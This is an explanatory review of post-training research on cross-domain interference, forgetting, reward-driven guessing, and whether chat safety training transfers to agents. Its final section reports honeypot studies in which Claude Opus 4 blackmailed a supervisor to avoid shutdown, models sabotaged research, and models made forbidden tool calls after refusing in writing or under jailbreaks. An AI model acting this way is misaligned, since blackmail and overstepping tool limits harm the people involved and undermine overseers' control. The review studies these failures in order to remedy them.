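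One clear disadvantage of joint training was that the model became worse at judging its own reasoning. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer. The instruction-tuned starting model judged this correctly 83.3% of the time, the weight-merged model 82.3% and the joint model 58.1%. The researchers attribute the decline to interference between domains. But the joint model had trained for 1,000 steps and each expert for 400, so longer training could also explain it. Testing the joint model at step 400 would help separate the two explanations.

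Some developers train one model on mixed subject areas, as with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, while others train experts and merge them, as with GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage on all its environments, from maths and software engineering to chat and safety, with 8,192 prompts in each batch.

### How an update for one domain damages another

Researchers usually look for interference in the gradients. Let $L_A$ be the loss for domain A, $g_A$ its gradient, and $\delta_B$ the change in the weights from training on domain B. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, split the effect on domain A into two terms:

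$$L_A(\theta+\delta_B)-L_A(\theta)=g_A^{\top}\delta_B+\tfrac12\,\delta_B^{\top}\bar H_A\,\delta_B.$$

$\bar H_A$ is the curvature of A's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. A plain gradient step on B with learning rate $\eta$ gives $\delta_B=-\eta g_B$, so the first term is $-\eta\,g_A^{\top}g_B$. This term lowers A's loss when the two gradients point in similar directions, so training on B helps A. It raises A's loss when they point in opposing directions and is zero when they are orthogonal.

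In reinforcement learning, gradients from different domains are often nearly orthogonal. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) attributes this partly to the advantages. Let $S_k$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $k$, and $\bar S$ the average over the group. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the gradient for a prompt can be written as

$$\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}A_kS_k=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}A_k\,(S_k-\bar S).$$

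In reinforcement learning, anything that all the rollouts have in common cancels out of the gradient, leaving only the differences between good and bad rollouts. Instruction tuning doesn't subtract the common parts, so they stay in the gradient and can conflict with those from other tasks.

Near-orthogonal gradients don't rule out one subject harming another, though. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, maths, general question answering and creative writing, in that order. Maths accuracy was 66.49% after the maths stage, 59.90% after question answering and 57.66% after creative writing. Yet during joint training, the maths and question-answering gradients were nearly orthogonal throughout.

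The measurement covers the whole model, so it can hide opposing effects. For example, if a model has two weights, with gradients $g_A=(3,1)$ and $g_B=(-1,3)$, the products are −3 for the first weight and +3 for the second, which sum to zero. Ding and colleagues found steady conflict in some parts of the network and agreement in others. Such effects also cancel in the first term of the formula, so they can't explain the damage by themselves. The curvature term can explain it, because once training on A has converged and $g_A$ is small, a small step in a direction where A's loss rises steeply can still do harm.

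To test whether the damage was local, the researchers looked for neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot during question-answering training, and had moved against the earlier maths update. They reset 1.3% of the neurons to their values from before that stage and recovered 20.4% of the lost maths accuracy. Resetting the same number of random neurons recovered none. Resetting 9.8% of units, including parts of the attention layers, recovered 57.4% and lowered question-answering performance by only 0.13 points. At the end of the maths stage, the curvature of the maths loss was 4.5 to 7.4 times higher in the direction of this reset than in random directions.

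Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, studied how consecutive updates can partly cancel when one lowers a token's probability and the next raises it again. In repeated trials with a maths update followed by a chat update, they measured the amount of reversal and the loss in maths performance. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69), compared with −0.19 between gradient alignment and the loss. Reversal therefore seems to be the better predictor, but the wide interval leaves the strength of the relationship uncertain.

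### What the remedies gain

The oldest of these remedies is gradient surgery, which removes the conflicting part of a gradient. When $g_A^{\top}g_B$ is negative, it replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A-\frac{g_A^{\top}g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B,$$

which is orthogonal to $g_B$. If the conflict is local, applying this to the whole model will miss most of it. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) therefore applies it to each module separately, after finding that conflict between maths and chat varied greatly across modules. A related method, CGPO, uses estimates of curvature to adjust the updates.

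Ding and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of training on the domains in sequence, then briefly returning to the one whose performance dropped. In their experiment, they returned to maths for 135 steps.

Lin and colleagues propose a method called OSOL, which gives one domain a larger weight at each step. It checks which tokens in that domain's responses became less likely in the previous update and adds a small penalty for making them more likely again. The penalty is meant to stop each update from undoing the one before.

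The table compares these methods with plain joint training. The first column comes from Ding and colleagues, and the other two come from Lin and colleagues, who trained on maths, code, instruction following and chat. Each score is an average over four domains, on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 65.62 | 43.00 | 35.11 |
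| Joint training with a KL penalty | – | 43.12 | 37.00 |
| Modular gradient surgery | – | 45.60 | 32.66 |
| CGPO | 65.30 | 45.28 | 35.28 |
| Sequence, then maths refresh | 66.39 | – | – |
| OSOL | – | 48.22 | 37.35 |

With the maths refresh, the sequence scored 0.77 points higher than joint training. The refresh raised maths from 64.80% to 66.04% and code from 48.61% to 51.05%, but lowered creative writing by about a point. The whole sequence took 1,350 steps, compared with 1,035 for the joint run. Ding and colleagues ran each setup only once and warn against reading much into small differences. The result is stronger evidence that a refresh can repair a sequence than that the sequence beats joint training.

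OSOL gained 5.2 points on the largest model, 4.8 of them from code, and 2.2 points on the 8-billion-parameter model. Plain joint training had lowered the largest model's code score from 33.1 to 26.0, while OSOL raised it to 45.3. On the smaller model, a standard KL penalty, which is much simpler, achieved most of the same gain. When Lin and colleagues replaced OSOL's token ranking with random weights, the smaller model's average fell to 18.4, below the untrained model's 22.4.

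Modular gradient surgery helped one model and hurt the other, and CGPO helped clearly in only one of three cases. A developer would do better to start with a KL penalty or a short refresh and use the more complex methods only if those fail.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies of training order directly contradict each other. The table shows how performance on the first domain changed after training on the second.

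| First domain, then second | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, then science or question answering | Maths: 82.8 → 83.3 | Maths: 66.5 → 59.9 |
| Science or question answering, then maths | Science: 38.3 → 25.4 | Question answering: 63.3 → 63.0 |

Yang and colleagues, who used the base model, found that training on science before maths was harmful, while Ding and colleagues found harm in training on maths before question answering. The starting models probably explain part of this difference. The base model had to learn from the science prompts how to answer such questions at all, so later maths training could undo a large gain. The thinking model already scored 60.6% on question answering before training and gained less than three points from it. Ding and colleagues also tested maths with much harder competition problems, where a slight decline in reasoning may lower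 scores more.

Results also differ on mixing logic puzzles with other domains. Compared with training on puzzles alone, accuracy on knights and knaves fell by 21 points in Li and colleagues' three-way mix but rose by seven in Yang and colleagues' mix. These puzzles made up about a seventh of Li and colleagues' mix and a third of Yang and colleagues', and Li and colleagues also trained on them for fewer passes. The drop is therefore more likely due to less training on the puzzles than to any conflict between logic and maths.

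*To Mix or To Merge* found little interference, while Lin and colleagues found that plain joint training barely improved their largest model's average. Differences in the rewards and in the models' earlier training may explain this. In *To Mix or To Merge*, programs checked the rewards in all five domains, and the model had already learned the basic skills from 14 million examples. Lin and colleagues included open-ended chat, where a reward model scores style and helpfulness, and the best response may look quite unlike a maths solution. These explanations remain untested because none of the experiments varied the starting model, the domains and the budget one at a time. Training both Qwen3-4B models on maths then science, and on science then maths, with the same prompts and tests, would settle the sharpest disagreement.

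## What happens to abilities the training prompts leave out?

A balanced mixture helps only with the domains that a developer thinks to include. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that no training prompt calls for, which researchers call forgetting. If the purpose of the training was to make the model more helpful or safer, they call the loss an alignment tax. A common measure is the average fall in accuracy over $M$ tasks outside the training set,

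$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(A_j^{\text{before}}-A_j^{\text{after}}\big),$$

where $A_j$ is the accuracy on task $j$. A negative drop means that the model improved.

Forgetting can be severe after SFT on a single task. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on one task at a time. Training on classification, where the response is only a label, lowered scores on generation tasks such as summarization by an average of 61.4%. Training on generation did not lower classification scores, but those were already near chance before fine-tuning and had little room to fall.

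### InstructGPT's alignment tax

The best-known case in RLHF is InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. In a sample from the same source, nearly half the prompts asked for new text, such as a story, and only 2.6% asked a question about a given passage. People preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-3's, but it scored lower on several public language tests. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt.

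| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (arithmetic and counting from a passage) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Most of the drop in performance on the first three tests seems to come from reinforcement learning. The SFT model in the table is similar but not identical to the one that reinforcement learning started from.

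The remedy was to continue pretraining during RLHF. The modified objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for responses that the policy has made more likely than they were under the SFT model. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, is the ordinary pretraining objective applied to text $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. It is the only term that involves text outside the RLHF prompts.

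Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of the pretraining mix, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times its default strength, the penalty didn't recover the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. The pretraining mix did recover them when $\gamma$ was 20 or more, and it reduced the reward less. The penalty probably failed because it is computed only on the training prompts.

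Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 after reinforcement learning, and mixing in pretraining data raised it only to 15.23.

### Same prompts, different amounts of forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts cause different amounts of forgetting, which suggests that narrow prompts alone are not enough to cause it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one task at a time. For SFT, the models imitated correct responses from a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task, then the drop on the other tasks, which included maths and two safety tests.

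| Trained on | Llama, SFT | Llama, GRPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT on Countdown also reduced Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, the chat test, from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%.

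The likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current responses. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 9.9% of the time, correct solution C 0.1% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training only removes the wrong answers, the proportions of the correct solutions stay the same, so the model gives A about 75% of the time and B about 25%. But if SFT uses a teacher who always writes C, the model has to stop giving A and B. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is about 0.9 in the first case and about 6.9 in the second.

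Further experiments by Chen and colleagues support this explanation. Models trained using GRPO without a KL penalty forgot about as little as those trained with one, except when Llama was trained on instruction following. Models trained using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. SFT on the model's own correct responses caused severe forgetting when the responses were collected once before training, but collecting new ones at the start of each epoch prevented most of it. A developer could therefore avoid much of the forgetting without running full reinforcement learning.

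Each run lasted only about 190 to 310 updates, so the results don't rule out a loss of abilities in longer training. In the researchers' simulations, models trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything they already did.

### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a more general rule. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, and no KL penalty for GRPO. Since the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new and earlier tasks that each method could reach. As the models learned the new task, their scores on earlier tasks hardly changed with GRPO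 but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on maths.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

A developer can measure this without any data from the old tasks.

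The rule was tested over many complete training runs on a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. The network was fine-tuned to label even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit, so many solutions were correct. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

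Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the solution the model learns matters more than the training method. They call reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the original model "RL's Razor." They prove a version of it for idealized conditions, though the proof concerns KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old one.

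Later results weaken the rule that KL divergence predicts forgetting more than they weaken the comparison between methods. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. When they trained a small Llama model on MMLU, imitating its own earlier responses produced a smaller KL divergence than imitating the larger model's responses (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (a drop of 34.6 points against 28.9). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a direct counterexample, in which the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more despite its larger KL divergence.

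Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. On graduate-level science questions in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model that imitated a larger Qwen model did better than the models trained with reinforcement learning. A Gemma model with the same teacher forgot much more, probably because the teacher's responses were less like its own.

### What narrow RLVR can still cost

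Training on maths alone can damage other skills, even with reinforcement learning. In *GCPO* (2026), training GLM4-9B on maths problems with GRPO lowered its score on a tool-use test by 15.0 points to 27.5, though its coding score rose slightly. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed, the tool-use score rose by 0.7 points. The harm from narrow prompts can therefore depend on how much the training can change the model.

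A model can also lose abilities within the subject it is being trained on. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one maths problem at a time. When training returned to the first problem, success on it rose from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but success on a family of problems the model had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23. Accuracy on a broader development set fell only from 78.1% to 75.0%.

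Maths training can also make a model overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that the probabilities a maths-trained model assigned to its correct and incorrect responses both rose during GRPO. The gap between them narrowed, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. An entropy bonus reduced the problem and an entropy penalty made it worse. The prompts were the same, so at least part of the overconfidence depends on the training objective. Instruction-following scores also tended to fall as entropy fell (rank correlation 0.63), whereas coding scores tended to rise (−0.89).

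Models may also stop admitting that they don't know an answer. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how often models left factual questions unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, compared with 76 for a version instruction-tuned on reasoning and 63 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. All three were right about 17% of the time on the questions they had all attempted. Instruction tuning on reasoning had nearly the same effect as reinforcement learning, so the change is not specific to RLVR.

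A reward for correctness gives the model a reason to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is better whenever the chance $p$ of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer costs $c$, guessing pays only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c},$$

or half the time for $c=1$. Adding more varied questions wouldn't remove the incentive to guess under the first reward. The effect on calibration is less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 left fewer questions unanswered than the model it was built from (81 against 480), yet its accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6% and its confidence became more reliable.

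Tu and colleagues warn that many reported changes partly reflect how researchers measured them. One small model had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but scored 30.9% in their standardized test. Another model scored higher in their test than its developers had reported on one benchmark (85.7% against 79.3%) and lower on another. On benchmarks as small as AIME, changing the random seed and sampling settings can move a score by three to five points.

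Memorization can inflate scores too. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, it produced the right answer 58% of the time, but it never did on the newer AIME 2025. AIME is much harder, which may explain part of the difference, but the result is reason for caution about MATH500 gains in Qwen models.

An apparent loss of ability can be a grading error. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of exactly zero for an open reasoning model on a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Guessing would score higher, so the grader probably failed to parse the model's answers.

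### Comparing the remedies

Phan and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as input. They trained it on visual reasoning problems, either alone or with replay, which means adding data for older abilities. Here that was general data on locating objects and reading text in images. The table shows results for two of the older abilities, then for two reasoning tests.

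| Training data | Segmentation | Reading text | Visual maths | University subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.13 | 39.49 | 26.29 | 25.55 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 40.74 | 33.87 |
| Replay in proportion to dataset sizes | 66.80 | 37.60 | 34.75 | 31.39 |
| Equal sampling from each source | 65.18 | 38.06 | 36.07 | 31.91 |
| Replay limited to half the reasoning data | 64.82 | 35.49 | 37.58 | 31.91 |
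| Equal sampling with a KL penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 33.98 | 29.59 |
| Equal sampling with adaptive weights | 67.24 | 39.72 | 40.83 | 34.15 |

Reasoning-only training worsened segmentation (marking out an object in an image) but raised scores on seven of the nine benchmarks in the full comparison. Every form of replay restored segmentation to about its original level or better. The amount of replay seems to have mattered little for segmentation, but all three simple mixtures did worse on reasoning than reasoning-only training, perhaps partly because they gave less practice on reasoning problems. Adding a KL penalty slightly improved text reading and further lowered the reasoning scores.

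The adaptive method, RECAP, did well on both kinds of test. It gives objective $k$ the weight

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives and $s_k$ is higher when an objective's loss has recently been falling or is unstable. The default $T$ is 5. After 100 steps, the scores for reasoning accuracy and answer format differed by about 0.3, so accuracy had only about 6% more weight. It is surprising that such a small difference would raise visual maths by almost five points over equal weights, and the result needs repeated runs.

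The theory of how much replay a model needs is still crude. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. In this mixture, SFT on new data alone reduces the old behaviour's share to zero, and if a fraction $\lambda$ of the data is replay, the old share ends at exactly $\lambda$. The mixture doesn't include prompts, so it can't represent a model that behaves one way in maths and another in chat. In the same analysis, reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour, but its target already includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning depend on the chosen targets as well as the method.

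A wider set of prompts may not be enough if the reward provides too little information. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to restore general abilities that a model had lost while learning to search. The model scored 36.3% on a logic test after GRPO on all the training prompts, compared with 46.9% when training included distillation from a teacher on the model's own responses. Part of that gap may come from new skills the model learned from the teacher's guidance on every token, rather than from restoring old ones.

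Replay remains common. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of an open Nemotron model whose replay data combined examples from the original post-training data with new responses from the unmodified model. Generating new responses lets a developer target particular skills even without the original data.

### Missing prompts, long training or the reward

Missing prompts are the most likely cause of the losses on segmentation and reading comprehension, since adding data from outside the main task largely reversed both. But missing prompts don't always cause such losses, as Chen and colleagues' models forgot little after GRPO on a single task.

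Longer training can further weaken abilities the prompts leave out. Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF for their smallest model from 256,000 responses to 512,000 while still mixing in pretraining data. Its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. The prompts and reward model stayed the same, but the longer run used each prompt about 16 times instead of 8.

The reward is a more likely cause of guessing and of some losses in general quality than missing prompts are. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), training for chat with a weaker reward model lowered scores on tests outside chat, while training with a stronger one preserved them. Pyatkin and colleagues' models also lost chat quality when they were rewarded only for meeting the stated constraints.

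Separating the three causes requires experiments that change one at a time:

- For narrowness, researchers can train on prompt sets of equal size but different variety, as Jin and colleagues did, and test abilities that neither set covers.
- For length, they can test checkpoints from a single run, using fresh prompts throughout so that repetition doesn't increase with time.
- For the reward, they can keep the prompts and number of steps fixed and add, for example, a penalty for wrong answers.

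*ReSI-Math* also matched the number of rollouts, using 33,600 each for its one-problem-at-a-time training and its ordinary GRPO run. Testing every combination of two prompt sets, two training lengths and two rewards would take eight kinds of run, each repeated with several seeds. Unlike the separate experiments, this design could also show whether narrow prompts do more harm as training gets longer.

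## Does safety training in chat carry over to agents?

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from chat prompts, where the worst they can do is write harmful text. Agents can also send emails, delete files or move money. If the safety prompts never include tools, a policy that behaves well only in chat can tie, in Barzdukas and colleagues' sense, with one that behaves well everywhere.

The best-known case is Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025. Nearly all the environments Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 harmlessness were chats without tools. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tested several remedies. They measured misbehaviour with honeypots, simulated situations that give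 the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The three main honeypots offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The safety training itself accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
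- The safety training didn't cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AI.

They now think this last explanation, a coverage gap, was largely responsible. One reason is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently shaped how the model acts as Claude more than how it acts as an AI in general. But the model still sabotaged the research quite often under the name Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the problem.

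The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories. Training on a much larger collection of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that pretraining knowledge affects misbehaviour, but not that a coverage gap caused it, because better stories might also offset a fault from another source.

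Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on harmlessness environments with a smaller model, and misbehaviour fell. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off during a scaled-down version of the safety training. This is good evidence that the safety training didn't reward blackmail, but much weaker evidence about capability training, since these runs concentrated on safety data.

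Other experiments suggest that capability training can make models less safe. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks, such as navigating websites, made models more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), training a model to answer questions with a search tool gradually undid the safety it had learned in instruction tuning. Penalizing harmful search queries during training restored that safety. Missing coverage in safety training can't fully explain these results, because the models behaved more safely with the same tools before the extra training. Both missing coverage and capability training may have affected Claude 4, but the published experiments don't measure how much each contributed.

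### Adding tools the model doesn't need

If the problem is a coverage gap, making the safety prompts more like agent prompts should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by running reinforcement learning on Claude Sonnet 4's base model after some initial fine-tuning. Their original environments covered many topics, but most contained a harmful request or a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around refusals) with little or no system prompt.

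The new prompts kept the user's original message and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. For example, the new version of a request for a phishing email might include a system prompt about a company that tests its staff's security awareness, along with definitions of calendar and file-search tools. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, so the task was still a chat.

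When the researchers mixed these environments with the simpler ones, the model improved faster on the honeypots. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* describes the drop in misbehaviour as substantial, but the results section describes only a "small but significant" improvement in the rate, which is the more cautious description and the better guide. The result also doesn't show whether the simpler mix would have caught up with longer training.

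The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool definitions, because the system prompts changed too. Some of the new system prompts gave reasons why helping with the harmful request was acceptable, which made the prompts harder as well as more varied. Two separate runs, one with only the tool definitions and one with only the new system prompts, would show which change mattered.

### Refusals when tools are available

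Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, provide independent evidence that tool definitions matter even when the model doesn't need them. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in several forms. In one, the model could see the tools but was told to answer in prose, and in another it was told to carry out the request with a tool. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

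| Model | Chat, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

All eight models refused less often in tool use than in chat, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 points. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop. A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference when no tools were provided. The models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools present a request had to register as more harmful before the models refused it. The tool definitions seem to act as a cue, as other features of a prompt can.

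The researchers used a language model to judge the chat responses but checked for particular tool calls in the tool conditions, so part of the gap may come from the different scoring methods. They also can't say which stage of training caused the gap.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. Their measure is

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

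Across five open-weight models, $\Delta$ ranged from 10% to 52%. The tool-use prompts specified which tools to use, so their wording differed from the chat versions. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt lowered $\Delta$ from 25% to 3% for a Gemma model, but only from 63% to 39% for a Qwen model. The Gemma model could evidently apply its refusals to tool calls but often didn't without a reminder.

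Commercial models have the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them on requests for protected data, most of which used jailbreaks. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls 80% of the time, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. GPT-5.2 often refused in writing but made a forbidden call anyway. This happened in 79% of its written refusals when the system prompt encouraged tool use.

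In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude led mainly because it avoided tools, not because it had better judgement. But in four of the six domains, any call to a data-accessing tool was forbidden, so avoiding those tools may have been the right judgement.

The gap is smaller in some newer models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful questions about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. All 11 refused less often when they had tools. The share of harmful questions that the model failed to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, but from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo. These tools only inspected the image, so the harm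 was still in the written answer, and the results may not apply to tools that change files or send money.

A zoom tool that just returned the original image had almost the same effect as a working one, so the tool's output wasn't the main cause. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. If so, some of the gap comes from long contexts, and adding unused tool definitions to short training chats might not fix it.

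Refusal also depends on the software around the model. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks at first, but they refused over 90% of them once the set-up included a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse. Part of the apparent failure of safety training to carry over to agents may therefore come from set-ups that provide no clear way to refuse.

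A model can refuse less often without producing more harmful responses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna alone and inside an agent program for drug research. The program lowered explicit refusals from 46.0% to 8.7%, but successful harmful responses also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

### Chat training that does carry over

One of Kutasov and colleagues' most effective datasets for making agents safer consisted entirely of chats. This contradicts a strict version of the coverage-gap explanation, which would imply that only agent prompts can have this effect.

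The researchers had first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model declined to misbehave in situations that closely resembled the honeypots. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using a system prompt with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and respecting established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses explained the model's ethical reasoning more fully, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

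In the chat dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The model discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible. The table compares the datasets.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Honeypot misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
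| Situations like the test, bad behaviour filtered out | 15% |
| Situations like the test, better reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| Situations like the test, better reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice chats (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice chats without the final rewrite | 19% |

The 1% for advice chats is derived from the researchers' statement that the final rewrite reduced misbehaviour 19-fold, though they give the rate as zero in their introduction. The advice chats performed as well as the largest test-like dataset with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. They also did better on a broader automated audit, which matters more because Anthropic had not designed the chats around either test.

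The last row of the table suggests that this success depended on response quality, and that the unusual prompts did little without it. In the final rewrite, a model revised each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, training on the advice chats was barely better than no extra training and slightly worse than training on the filtered test-like data. Skipping an earlier step, which rewrote the prompts, raised misbehaviour only to 2%, within the margin of error.

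The prompts may still explain why the advice chats needed so little data. However, the responses in those chats went through a rewriting step that the test-like responses did not, so the 28-fold reduction in data can't confidently be attributed to the prompts. The advice chats were also chosen for being unlike the test, which isn't the same as being varied. The reinforcement learning experiment with unused tools is more direct evidence about prompt variety, but its effect was small.

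Most of these dataset comparisons used instruction tuning because it is faster to test. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning.

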